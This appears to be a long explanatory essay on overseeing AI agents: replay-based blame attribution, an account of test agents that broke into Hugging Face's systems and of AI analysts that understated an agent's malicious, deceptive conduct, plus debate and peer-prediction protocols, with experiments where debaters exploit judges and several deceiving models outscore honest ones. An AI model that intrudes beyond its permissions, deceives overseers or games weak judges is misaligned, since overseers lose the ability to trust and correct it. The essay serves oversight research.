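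Chen and colleagues tried a form of replay that takes less computation. Their auditor proposes up to three suspect steps and describes what each agent should have done. The system then runs again up to a suspect step, where a program changes the agent's input to steer it away from the mistake. The auditor watches the next three steps for signs of improvement. This raised the share of correctly identified steps from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, a gain of six runs out of 220.

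This method would not settle which agent caused the failure in the pump example. The next three steps all improve if the log reader reports 15 percent at step 2, and step 6 improves if the checker opens the log at step 5. Both agents would meet the method's test, so the choice between them would still depend on the definition.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their replay doesn't prove that a correction would have rescued the whole run. They stop after three steps because chance has more influence the longer a run continues, and because many of the systems have design faults that would make them fail anyway. The new input may also give the agent a useful hint, in which case an improvement wouldn't prove that the original mistake caused the failure. And the same auditor both names the suspect and decides what the right behaviour is, so it can be wrong about either.

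Replaying a run also requires a copy of the environment the agents acted in. This is fairly easy to make for a programming task, harder for a web search whose results have changed, and impossible for last winter. Last winter could be simulated instead, but if the simulator contained the same misunderstanding as the log reader, the replay would wrongly show that the log reader was not at fault.

When outcomes are noisy, it may not be clear that anything failed. The benchmarks use tasks with right answers or tests. But if the pump's chance of breaking down is correctly estimated at 4 percent, about one in 25 such pumps will break down after a sound decision. An auditor told to name the culprit would then blame an agent that had done nothing wrong.

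### Motives in 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The agents' reasons were unclear. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate, two from METR, a research nonprofit, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

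OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. These were better evidence about motive than a log of outputs, because they show what reasons the agents gave while acting. They are weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour, as are the explanations that models give for forecasts.

The records also had faults. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and about 7 percent contained some false entries. The investigators found only minor, easily spotted false entries, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden ones. They estimate that they had slightly over 90 percent of the activity on the agents' shared message board, so missing records are probably not the main reason to doubt their conclusion.

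A bigger problem was that people could read only a small part of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked it and found errors, some of which had gone unnoticed for a while, and they expect that others remain.

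The errors were probably systematic. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and Wijk and colleagues worry that this made their own picture of the agents' reasoning too charitable. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk describes the AI analysis as "very credulous". This could distort conclusions about motive, because a credulous reader tends to accept whatever reason an agent gives.

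In one case, the investigators judged an agent's conduct plainly malicious and deceptive, but their analysis agent's summary didn't make this clear. They had a second analysis agent review the case, and instead of correcting the summary, it suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too worrying. Both analysis agents understated how bad the conduct was, though the investigators saw no evidence that either was lying.

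The investigators also considered whether GPT-5.6 Sol might have deliberately misled them. They did not notice it lying, but are "not confident we would have detected it if it occurred". According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but doubts that this will remain true of future models. The investigators say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine by hand, but that investigating it without AI in the time available would have been completely infeasible.

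As with the pump, a stronger conclusion would have required counterfactual runs. If the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, telling them should have removed most of their reason for the attack. The investigators couldn't test this on the main model involved because OpenAI had withdrawn it, even from its own researchers.

The investigators also couldn't say where the motive came from. The questions they had agreed on with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry should cover both and could take weeks or months.

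## Letting two agents argue before a weaker judge

The Hugging Face investigators had a second analysis agent review a doubtful summary, but nobody was rewarding it for finding fault, and it was as lenient as the first. In *debate*, one agent defends an answer, a second is rewarded for exposing errors in it, and a judge who couldn't check the answer unaided decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method, but its only experiment used images of handwritten digits.

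### Why honesty should win

Debate is a zero-sum game, so whatever one agent wins, the other loses. In its *recursive* form, the first agent supports its answer with smaller claims. The second picks one to dispute, and the first breaks that claim into smaller ones. They repeat this until the disputed claim is small enough for the judge to check. If an argument has 1,024 steps and each round halves the disputed part, ten rounds narrow the dispute to a single step.

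Suppose the maintenance planner defends its 4 percent estimate for the pump. The opponent narrows its objection from the planner's reading of the whole vibration log to one week, then to a single entry, which the engineer checks. A planner that expects a misreading to be exposed this way has reason to read the log correctly. But this works only if the opponent can find the flaw and the engineer can recognize it.

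Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with little computing power can settle much harder questions by judging a debate than it could alone, if both debaters have unlimited computing power. They also warned that training could be unsafe even if it would eventually lead to honest debate.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Nearly all experiments on debate use questions whose answers the researchers know, and measure how often the judge answers correctly. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had debaters argue about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped the judge, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text, so debaters probably helped partly by quoting useful passages.

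Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. On every task, debate beat *consultancy*, in which a single agent argues for a randomly assigned answer. Consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat a judge answering alone.

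Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, made the comparison fairer. A strong model wrote an answer and argued for it, and the same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems that test cases could check and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2 with known solutions. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly.

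The table shows how much the score changed when the judge also heard from a critic. The last two columns show the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in score (points) | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
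| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, judges approved fewer wrong answers. Their critics were better than the judges at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges tested the critics' objections. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized what the critic said. These differences may explain why only some pairs benefited, but there were only five pairs, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

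A single critique worked as well as a full debate. The method therefore needs less computation, but the experiment provides little evidence about the repeated narrowing that the theory depends on. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will also help with tasks such as designing experiments, where there is no program to check the answer, but they haven't tested this.

### Human judges and trained debaters

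In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people in five experiments, using claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the general topic.

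Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate and fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, after consultancy. The debate figures fit a group of 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. If all 92 had guessed by tossing a coin, at least 53 would have been right about 9 percent of the time, so the judges may not have ended up better than chance. A debate that merely made people doubt their beliefs and guess would have raised accuracy from 41 to about 50 percent. The consultancy group doesn't rule this out, because it started near 50 percent and guessing would have barely changed its accuracy.

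Groups of judges did better. With weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The researchers also report that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent. However, the p-value was 1.0, so this result is not evidence of an effect.

Debate did less for model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent after debate, though that fall could be due to chance. When copies of similar judges discussed their verdicts, those in the minority switched more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The reverse was true in more diverse panels.

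These experiments used debate only to help a judge, but the original proposal was to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 that did so. Wells and colleagues found that training with a weaker model as the judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking than with ordinary training on an AI system's ratings.

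*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions, which have no answer key, and recorded the models' own views beforehand. Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. This is mildly encouraging if the models' beliefs tend to be true, but an experiment on subjective questions can't show whether they are.

### A flaw that neither side can find

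Debate has a more basic problem when an argument is long. Suppose it has 100 steps, one of them is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The opponent can only pick a step at random, so the judge finds the flaw 1 percent of the time and the dishonest debater wins the other 99 percent. The judge would need about 300 debates to have a 95 percent chance of finding the flaw at least once.

A heavy penalty for being caught would not solve this, because judges make mistakes too. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of sound steps, a perfect argument loses 1 percent of its debates and the flawed one loses about 2 percent, so the penalty would fall on honest debaters about half as often as on dishonest ones. The judge also can't accept the opponent's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because an opponent could say that about any long argument, even a sound one.

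Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the claims about the ranges is false, but they can't tell which without factoring the number, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

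In this example the judge could run the quick test herself, but most questions people would want to settle by debate have no such test. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the problem also arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020. Elasky and colleagues say that it doesn't directly apply to their format, so their results don't show whether debate can overcome it.

### Writing out the whole argument

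One reply is to require arguments whose flaws can be found. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the first agent writes out its entire argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In a 100-step argument with one bad step, the opponent can predict how the judge would rule on each step and point to the bad one.

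The method is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs little more computing power than the reasoning itself takes, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the honest side wins every time.

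The proof assumes that there is a complete argument that people could check given enough time. This excludes answers that an AI system can reach only by reasoning too long or too strange for anyone to follow. The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement on any step, which may overstate their ability, according to the paper. Finally, it assumes that the human answer to each step is correct.

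Writing everything out is also a lot of work. A programming agent would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In a recursive debate, it would only have to explain the pieces its opponent disputed.

### When human judgements are random

People often disagree about a step, and the same person may answer differently on another day. The 2023 paper therefore includes a second version of debate, in which each human answer is a random draw. In its example, an agent reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to decide whether to leave out a study for a clear flaw in its methods. The agent states how likely a person is to call the study flawed, such as 75 percent, rather than claiming that it is flawed.

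The debate then proceeds in these steps:

1. Each debater supplies a random number, and the two together decide whether this run of the argument treats the study as flawed, with a 75 percent chance of yes. Neither debater can fix the result alone.
2. The argument continues to the next step unless the opponent objects to the 75 percent.
3. If the opponent objects, the judge puts the question to many people. The first agent wins if close to 75 percent of them say yes, and otherwise the opponent wins.

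This version also assumes that small errors in the probabilities don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. If each judgement's probability is off by at most 1 percentage point, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K* points. In the worst case, *K* grows with the length of the argument, and the number of human judgements grows with *K*².

The theorem guarantees the honest side at least a 60 percent chance of winning, and repeating the debate can raise that chance. For a fixed *K*, the number of human judgements is constant but very large. As written, the protocol requires 192 × (150*K*)² × log 100 answers from the judge to settle one objection, or about 20 million when *K* is 1. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. Still, with *K* = 1 the judge has to tell whether the stated 75 percent is right to within a sixth of a percentage point.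 Even an ordinary survey would need about 270,000 answers to get a standard error of half that size.

A more basic limitation is that the judge tests a prediction about people's judgements. If 75 percent of readers would see a flaw that isn't there, the agent that predicts 75 percent wins. The method can therefore handle disagreement among reviewers but not a bias they share. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list flawed human judgement as an open problem. A later paper, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), studies doubly efficient checks of this general kind with one agent instead of two.

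### Putting probabilities on the parts

The 2025 paper keeps the recursion but changes the opponent's task. One agent, the *prover*, breaks its claim into parts. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each part is to be true, not find the flaw. The prover then chooses a part and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the chosen part until they reach one small enough for a person to judge.

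Suppose again that a claim is true only if all 100 of its parts are true, and that neither side can find the one false part. The estimator can say that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be false. Each part then has a 99 percent chance of being true, while the whole claim has a zero percent chance. To gain on average, the prover has to show that one of the 99 percent estimates is wrong. If it picks a part at random and says that the estimate is too low, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, for an average of zero.

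The estimator can't give estimates for the parts that conflict with its estimate for the whole. In each round, the prover earns a reward if it predicts the direction of any mismatch between the estimator's new estimates and its earlier one. The rewards grow each round, so an honest prover that loses early can make up for it when the estimator's estimates finally have to match a human judgement.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward to almost nothing. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the extra amount grows roughly as 2<sup>3*q*</sup>, where *q* is the number of parts in each round. With 100 parts, that is 2<sup>300</sup>, so a real debate would have to split claims into a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to construct one can't be run because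 it needs the true answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds one.

An honest prover can win only if it knows the right answer to every part it raises and its argument is *stable*. Stable means that if each part is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* should be small. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so *ρ* is 4.

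A chain of reasoning that fails if any step fails is much less stable. When a claim needs both its parts, *ρ* is 2, and an argument of 100 steps takes seven rounds of halving. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as *ρ* to the power of the number of rounds. Here that is 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, which is no better than checking steps at random. The protocol therefore helps most when a conclusion has plenty of overlapping evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that agents could write the mathematical parts of an argument as proofs for a computer to check, and leave the rest to debate.

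An honest prover with only an unstable argument will tend to lose, even if its answer is true. The protocol rejects some true claims because it can't distinguish them from false ones argued in the same way. This is reasonable when a false claim could do serious harm, but it limits what such debates can settle. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three of the authors later corrected it. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a single debate can still go wrong. The paper reports no experiments with language models.

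### Looking where agents part ways

Agents can also disagree without being assigned to argue. Many systems have several agents answer the same question and then vote, which works poorly if their errors are correlated. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how shared errors limit the benefit of adding votes. By that formula, if the correlation between agents' errors is 0.2, the share of right answers among 100 agents varies about as much as it would among five independent ones.

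Their method, AgentAuditor, looks for the points where the agents' reasoning diverges. A program splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing to form a tree. At each fork, a model called the auditor reads the shared reasoning up to that point and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the better-supported branch. In one example, it rejected a branch that had counted a person who wasn't in the problem. The researchers trained the auditor on forks where they knew which branch led to the right answer, and varied how many agents supported that branch so that the auditor wouldn't learn to follow the majority.

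The table shows how often each method chose the right answer on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (AMC). The "majority wrong" columns cover only problems that at least one agent got right.

| Method | GSM8K, majority wrong | GSM8K, majority right | AMC, majority wrong | AMC, majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Model judge | 6.7% | 89.6% | 72.7% | 83.3% |
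| AgentAuditor | 65.4% | 97.3% | 81.8% | 91.7% |

AgentAuditor recovered most of the right answers that a vote would have lost, and it seldom overturned a correct majority. The comparison with the model judge is less reliable. In the paper's main results, that judge scored about 83 percent on GSM8K as a whole, but the rates in the table would give it roughly 77 percent at most. The two sets of results probably come from different conditions, so the 59-point gap may be overstated. On AMC, 81.8 and 72.7 percent would match 9 and 8 correct answers out of 11, a lead of one problem.

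Across all problems in four benchmarks, the gain over voting averaged about 3 percentage points. It was less than one point on GSM8K when the agents used the strongest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, which left few errors to correct. All the models were small by current standards. All the questions had answer keys, which the auditor needed for its training.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do little if every agent makes the same mistake, because the tree then has no fork at that point. A debate would also fail there if the opponent shared the mistake. Shared mistakes are also a problem for methods that have no judge and score agents on how well their answers predict each other's.

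## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

In *peer prediction*, several people or AI systems answer the same question, and each earns a reward based on how well its answer predicts someone else's. Unlike debate, this doesn't need a judge who can recognize a flaw once someone points it out. Nobody has to know the right answer, even later, so researchers have proposed the method for questions whose answers will never be known.

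### Why rewarding agreement fails

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) developed the method for product reviews, academic refereeing and similar judgements. The simplest reward, paying reviewers for agreeing with the next reviewer, fails when one answer is common. In the paper's example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience with 85 percent of good products and 45 percent of bad ones. After a bad experience, a buyer should suspect that the product is bad, but the next buyer still has a 54 percent chance of a good experience. A buyer paid for agreement would therefore report a good experience after having a bad one.

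Miller and colleagues instead turn each report into a forecast of the next one. If a buyer reports a bad experience, the site calculates a 54 percent chance that the next buyer will report a good one; if she reports a good experience, the chance is 71 percent. The site scores the forecast against the next report with a proper scoring rule, such as the log score. After a bad experience, an honest report scores −0.69 on average and a false one −0.75. Honesty is therefore a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that nobody can do better by changing only her own strategy.

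But it is also an equilibrium for every buyer to report a good experience whatever happened. Each then scores the logarithm of 0.71, or −0.34, while honest buyers average −0.63. A buyer who instead reported a bad experience would score −0.62, so nobody gains by being the first to tell the truth. Miller and colleagues suggest defences against collusion, such as choosing whose report to compare only after everyone has answered, looking for suspicious patterns, and sometimes hiring an outside expert.

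The method also requires that one person's experience carry information about another's report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for economic theory, notes that otherwise giving the same answer every time does at least as well as answering honestly. One of the AI research methods it tested proposed a peer-prediction scheme for getting honest grades, but that research method's own reviewer rejected the scheme.

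The original version also requires knowing how often products are good and how buyers experience them. In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published the *Bayesian truth serum*, a method that doesn't require this. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. If 30 percent of people choose an answer and the typical prediction was 20 percent, it scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or about 0.41. This rewards honesty if people who hold a view expect it to be more common than others do. *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a page from an MIT research group, lists medical diagnoses, chess and political forecasts among the method's applications.

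### Forecasts that nobody can check

Some forecasts concern events too far in the future to score, or policies that a government may never adopt. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing forecasters with good records into two teams and paying each forecaster for predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully does best by researching it carefully too.

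A forecaster could also expect the others to be lazy. In the paper's example, three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium. Karger and colleagues show that only the last remains an equilibrium if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the work. But that argument depends on the prize requiring everyone to match. When the target is the median of a team of 12, one conscientious forecaster barely moves it, so the lazy equilibrium remains. The paper's other remedies, such as recruiting people who care about their reputations and having outside judges rate their explanations, don't depend on the prize.

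To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They told one group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to the outcome, and a second group that prizes would go to the forecasts closest to an expert panel's. A third group had a prize draw that didn't depend on accuracy. The table shows each group's median error, measured in standard deviations from the third group's average.

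| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error over the full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reward for matching the experts | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Reward for matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The 17 experts | −0.87 | −0.82 |

People who tried to match the experts did almost as well as those who tried to match the outcome, though the gap in the last column was statistically significant. However, the experts were competing for prizes based on the real outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, points out that reciprocal scoring differs because nobody's reward depends on the outcome. The study therefore shows that people will work to predict careful forecasters, but it doesn't show that two groups who only predict each other will stay careful.

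Karger and colleagues used two such teams, of 12 forecasters each, to estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. This was mainly a demonstration of the method, because nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for risks where forecasters wait a long time to learn how accurate they were, but the method would be just as hard to check there.

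### A source, a target and an expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted peer prediction to language models. Several models, the *participants*, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the *source*, another is the *target*, and a separate model called the *expert* tries to predict the target's answer. The expert first estimates how likely the target's answer is without seeing the source's, then estimates again after reading it. The source's score is

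log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

A source scores well if its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer. The participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average score as a source. The expert can be much weaker than the participants, because it only has to predict an answer, not judge whether it is right. The system can also reward the expert with a log score for its predictions, but the experiments didn't do this.

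Suppose two agents answer a yes-or-no question, and the expert initially gives each answer a 50 percent chance. Each agent is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent, of the time. After reading an honest source, the expert should therefore give a 68 percent chance that the target agrees. The source scores log(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, if the target agrees, and log(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, if it doesn't. Its average score is 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.066 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural).

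The average for other strategies depends on what the expert expects.

| Source's strategy | Expert expects honesty | Expert knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Always "yes" | −0.069 | 0 |
| Opposite of its honest answer | −0.21 | 0.066 |

A constant answer scores zero once the expert recognizes it, because it doesn't change the prediction. Buyers therefore no longer gain by all reporting good experiences, as they did in the original scheme. But an agent that always reverses its answers scores as well as an honest one if the expert knows it does so, because its answers carry the same information. The case in the middle column probably applies more to language models, because an expert reading ordinary text will usually take "yes" to mean yes.

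The score is also noisy. For an honest source, its standard deviation on a single question is about 0.35, so it takes about 110 independent questions before the average of 0.066 is two standard errors above zero.

### What the theorems cover

Qiu and colleagues first extend an existing theorem to any number of participants. The extended theorem assumes that each participant has one private answer and that all participants and experts share a *prior*, which here means they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of private answers is. Under these assumptions, honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher score.

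The proof uses the fact that an honest source's average score equals the *mutual information* between its answer and the target's, which measures how much knowing one answer helps you predict the other. Changing an answer can't add information about the target's answer, though it can remove some. So if everyone else is honest and the expert expects honesty, an agent can't raise its average score by lying or leaving out part of its answer.

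In this theorem, an honest answer is whatever the agent privately concluded, which may be wrong. The theorem also allows other equilibria that score as well as honesty, such as one where everyone reverses their answers and the expert knows it. It doesn't show that training will reach the equilibrium it describes.

Models trained on different data won't share a prior. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a second theorem in which priors vary. It requires that the participants' and experts' priors come from the same population and don't differ without limit. With *n* participants and *m* experts, honesty is then nearly the best strategy, in the sense that nobody can gain more than *ε* on average by abandoning it. This holds with probability 1 − *δ* if both *m* and *n* are at least

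(16(*I*<sub>0</sub> + *L*<sub>0</sub>)/*ε*) × log((*I*<sub>0</sub> + *L*<sub>0</sub>)/*ε* + |*A*|/*δ*).

Here *I*<sub>0</sub> limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, *L*<sub>0</sub> limits how far two priors can differ, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. The idea is that a lie designed to fool one expert is unlikely to fool a large and varied group.

In the yes-or-no example, *I*<sub>0</sub> is about 0.45. If agents' prior probabilities of a "yes" range from 40 to 60 percent, *L*<sub>0</sub> is about 0.41. The formula then requires about 1,900 participants and 1,900 experts to have a 95 percent probability of limiting the gain from lying to 0.03 nats, which is less than half of what honesty earns. Fewer may be enough, because the formula gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But the proof contains a similar term with *ε*² in place of *ε*,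 which would require far more participants and experts. The main training experiment had four participants and one expert.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers. This made it less accurate, and they then tried to undo the damage without answer keys. Four copies of the original Llama model, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions from a set of 37,079 on mathematics, science, law and other subjects. The expert was SmolLM, which has 135 million parameters. The researchers then used DPO to train the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score.

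This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the model that supplied the training signal couldn't have answered many of the questions itself. It also worked better than training on grades from a model judge, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

The result is easier to explain when three of the four participants are honest, because their answers support each other and the deceptive copy stands out. The damaged model was also relearning what the original model already knew. When Qiu and colleagues applied the same training to models that nobody had trained to deceive, it hardly changed their accuracy. So the experiment shows that peer prediction can repair a model when most of its peers are honest, but not that it can teach a model to answer questions its peers get wrong.

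### Weak experts and strong participants

Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. The experts had 135 million to 7 billion parameters, and the participants had 2 to 27 billion. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was large, including when participants were more than 100 times the expert's size.

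The paper explains this surprising result by comparing the expert to a juror. A strong juror can work out most of the answer alone and gains little from the source. A weak juror depends on the source, so a helpful answer improves its prediction a lot and a misleading one makes it much worse. This widens the gap between the scores for honest and deceptive answers.

Detecting deception is different from detecting mistakes. In a separate test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured how well each score correlated with whether an answer was correct.

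| Size of expert or judge (parameters) | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the two largest experts, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. The best peer-prediction expert roughly matched a judge six times its size, but the largest judge did better than both. A developer with a capable, trustworthy judge should therefore use it. Peer prediction is more promising when the only available judges are much weaker than the models they would grade.

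Qiu and colleagues attribute the low correlations to comparing a continuous score with a label that can only be right or wrong. This explains only part of the shortfall, because scores that followed a bell curve and separated right from wrong answers perfectly would still have a correlation of about 0.8 if half the answers were right. Averaging the scores by subject raised the correlation with accuracy to 0.50. Averaging is useful for comparing models over many questions but doesn't make the score for one answer more reliable.

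The correlation also varied by subject. It was about 0.80 for mathematics and 0.82 for biology, but 0.02 for humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suggest this is because models' priors differ less in scientific subjects. The scores were most reliable in subjects where people could usually check the answers anyway, so the experiments provide little support for using the scores on questions that experts disagree about.

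The choice of expert also matters. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the honest copy scored higher on between 44 and 81 percent of questions, depending on the pairing. A bigger gap in size didn't always help. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was a good expert for most models smaller than itself. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on tasks with known answers and keeping the best. This is sensible, but an expert that works on those tasks may not work on tasks without known answers.

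### The highest score for a shared mistake

Suppose the two agents in the yes-or-no example are copies of one model and always give the same answer. Each is still right 80 percent of the time. Once the expert learns that they always agree, the source's answer raises its probability for the target's answer from 50 to 100 percent. The source scores log(1/0.5), or about 0.69 nats, which is the maximum average on such a question and more than ten times what the independent agents scored. The score would be the same if both agents were always wrong, or if both copied the same coin toss.

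| How the two agents' answers relate | How often they agree | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 68% | 0.066 |
| Same answer on half the questions, independent on the rest | 84% | 0.25 |
| Always the same answer | 100% | 0.69 |

Even if the expert's predictions still assumed independent errors, the identical agents would score 0.31 on every question. These results are consistent with the theorem, because both agents report what they privately concluded. The score rewards them when their answers predict each other, and the expert can't distinguish agreement on the truth from a shared mistake.

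Subtracting the expert's first estimate provides some protection against rewarding shared mistakes. If a question contains a well-known trap and the expert gives a 95 percent chance that the target will fall for it, a source that makes the same mistake scores at most log(1/0.95), or about 0.05. A shared mistake scores highly only when the expert doesn't expect it. A weaker expert will probably foresee fewer of these mistakes, although weaker experts were often better at exposing deception.

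The water utility could run into this problem if it asked three agents which pumps to replace. Suppose two of them always agree because they rely on the same summary of the vibration logs, which leaves out the odd readings. The third reads the full logs and agrees with them on 80 percent of pumps. If each answer is equally common and the expert knows these rates, the third agent scores 0.19 on average and the other two score 0.44 each. The third could raise its score to 0.69 by relying on the summary too, so training on these scores would teach it to stop reading the full logs.

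The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers agents that can alter their one private answer, not agents that can choose which evidence to base it on. Miller and colleagues describe a related problem in review panels, where an economist who knows how computer scientists will see a proposal may shade her own report towards their view. Their suggestion is to ask her separately for her own opinion and for the one she expects the computer scientists to hold. The utility could likewise ask each agent what the summary implies and what the full log implies, though only someone who had read the log could tell whether the second answer was genuine.

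### What happens when several agents deceive

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover an agent that deceives on its own, not a group that colludes. In a first test, they used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies scored higher than a single deceiver, but two or three deceivers scored higher than the honest copies. The deceivers hadn't agreed on a lie beforehand, so deliberate collusion could be harder to detect.

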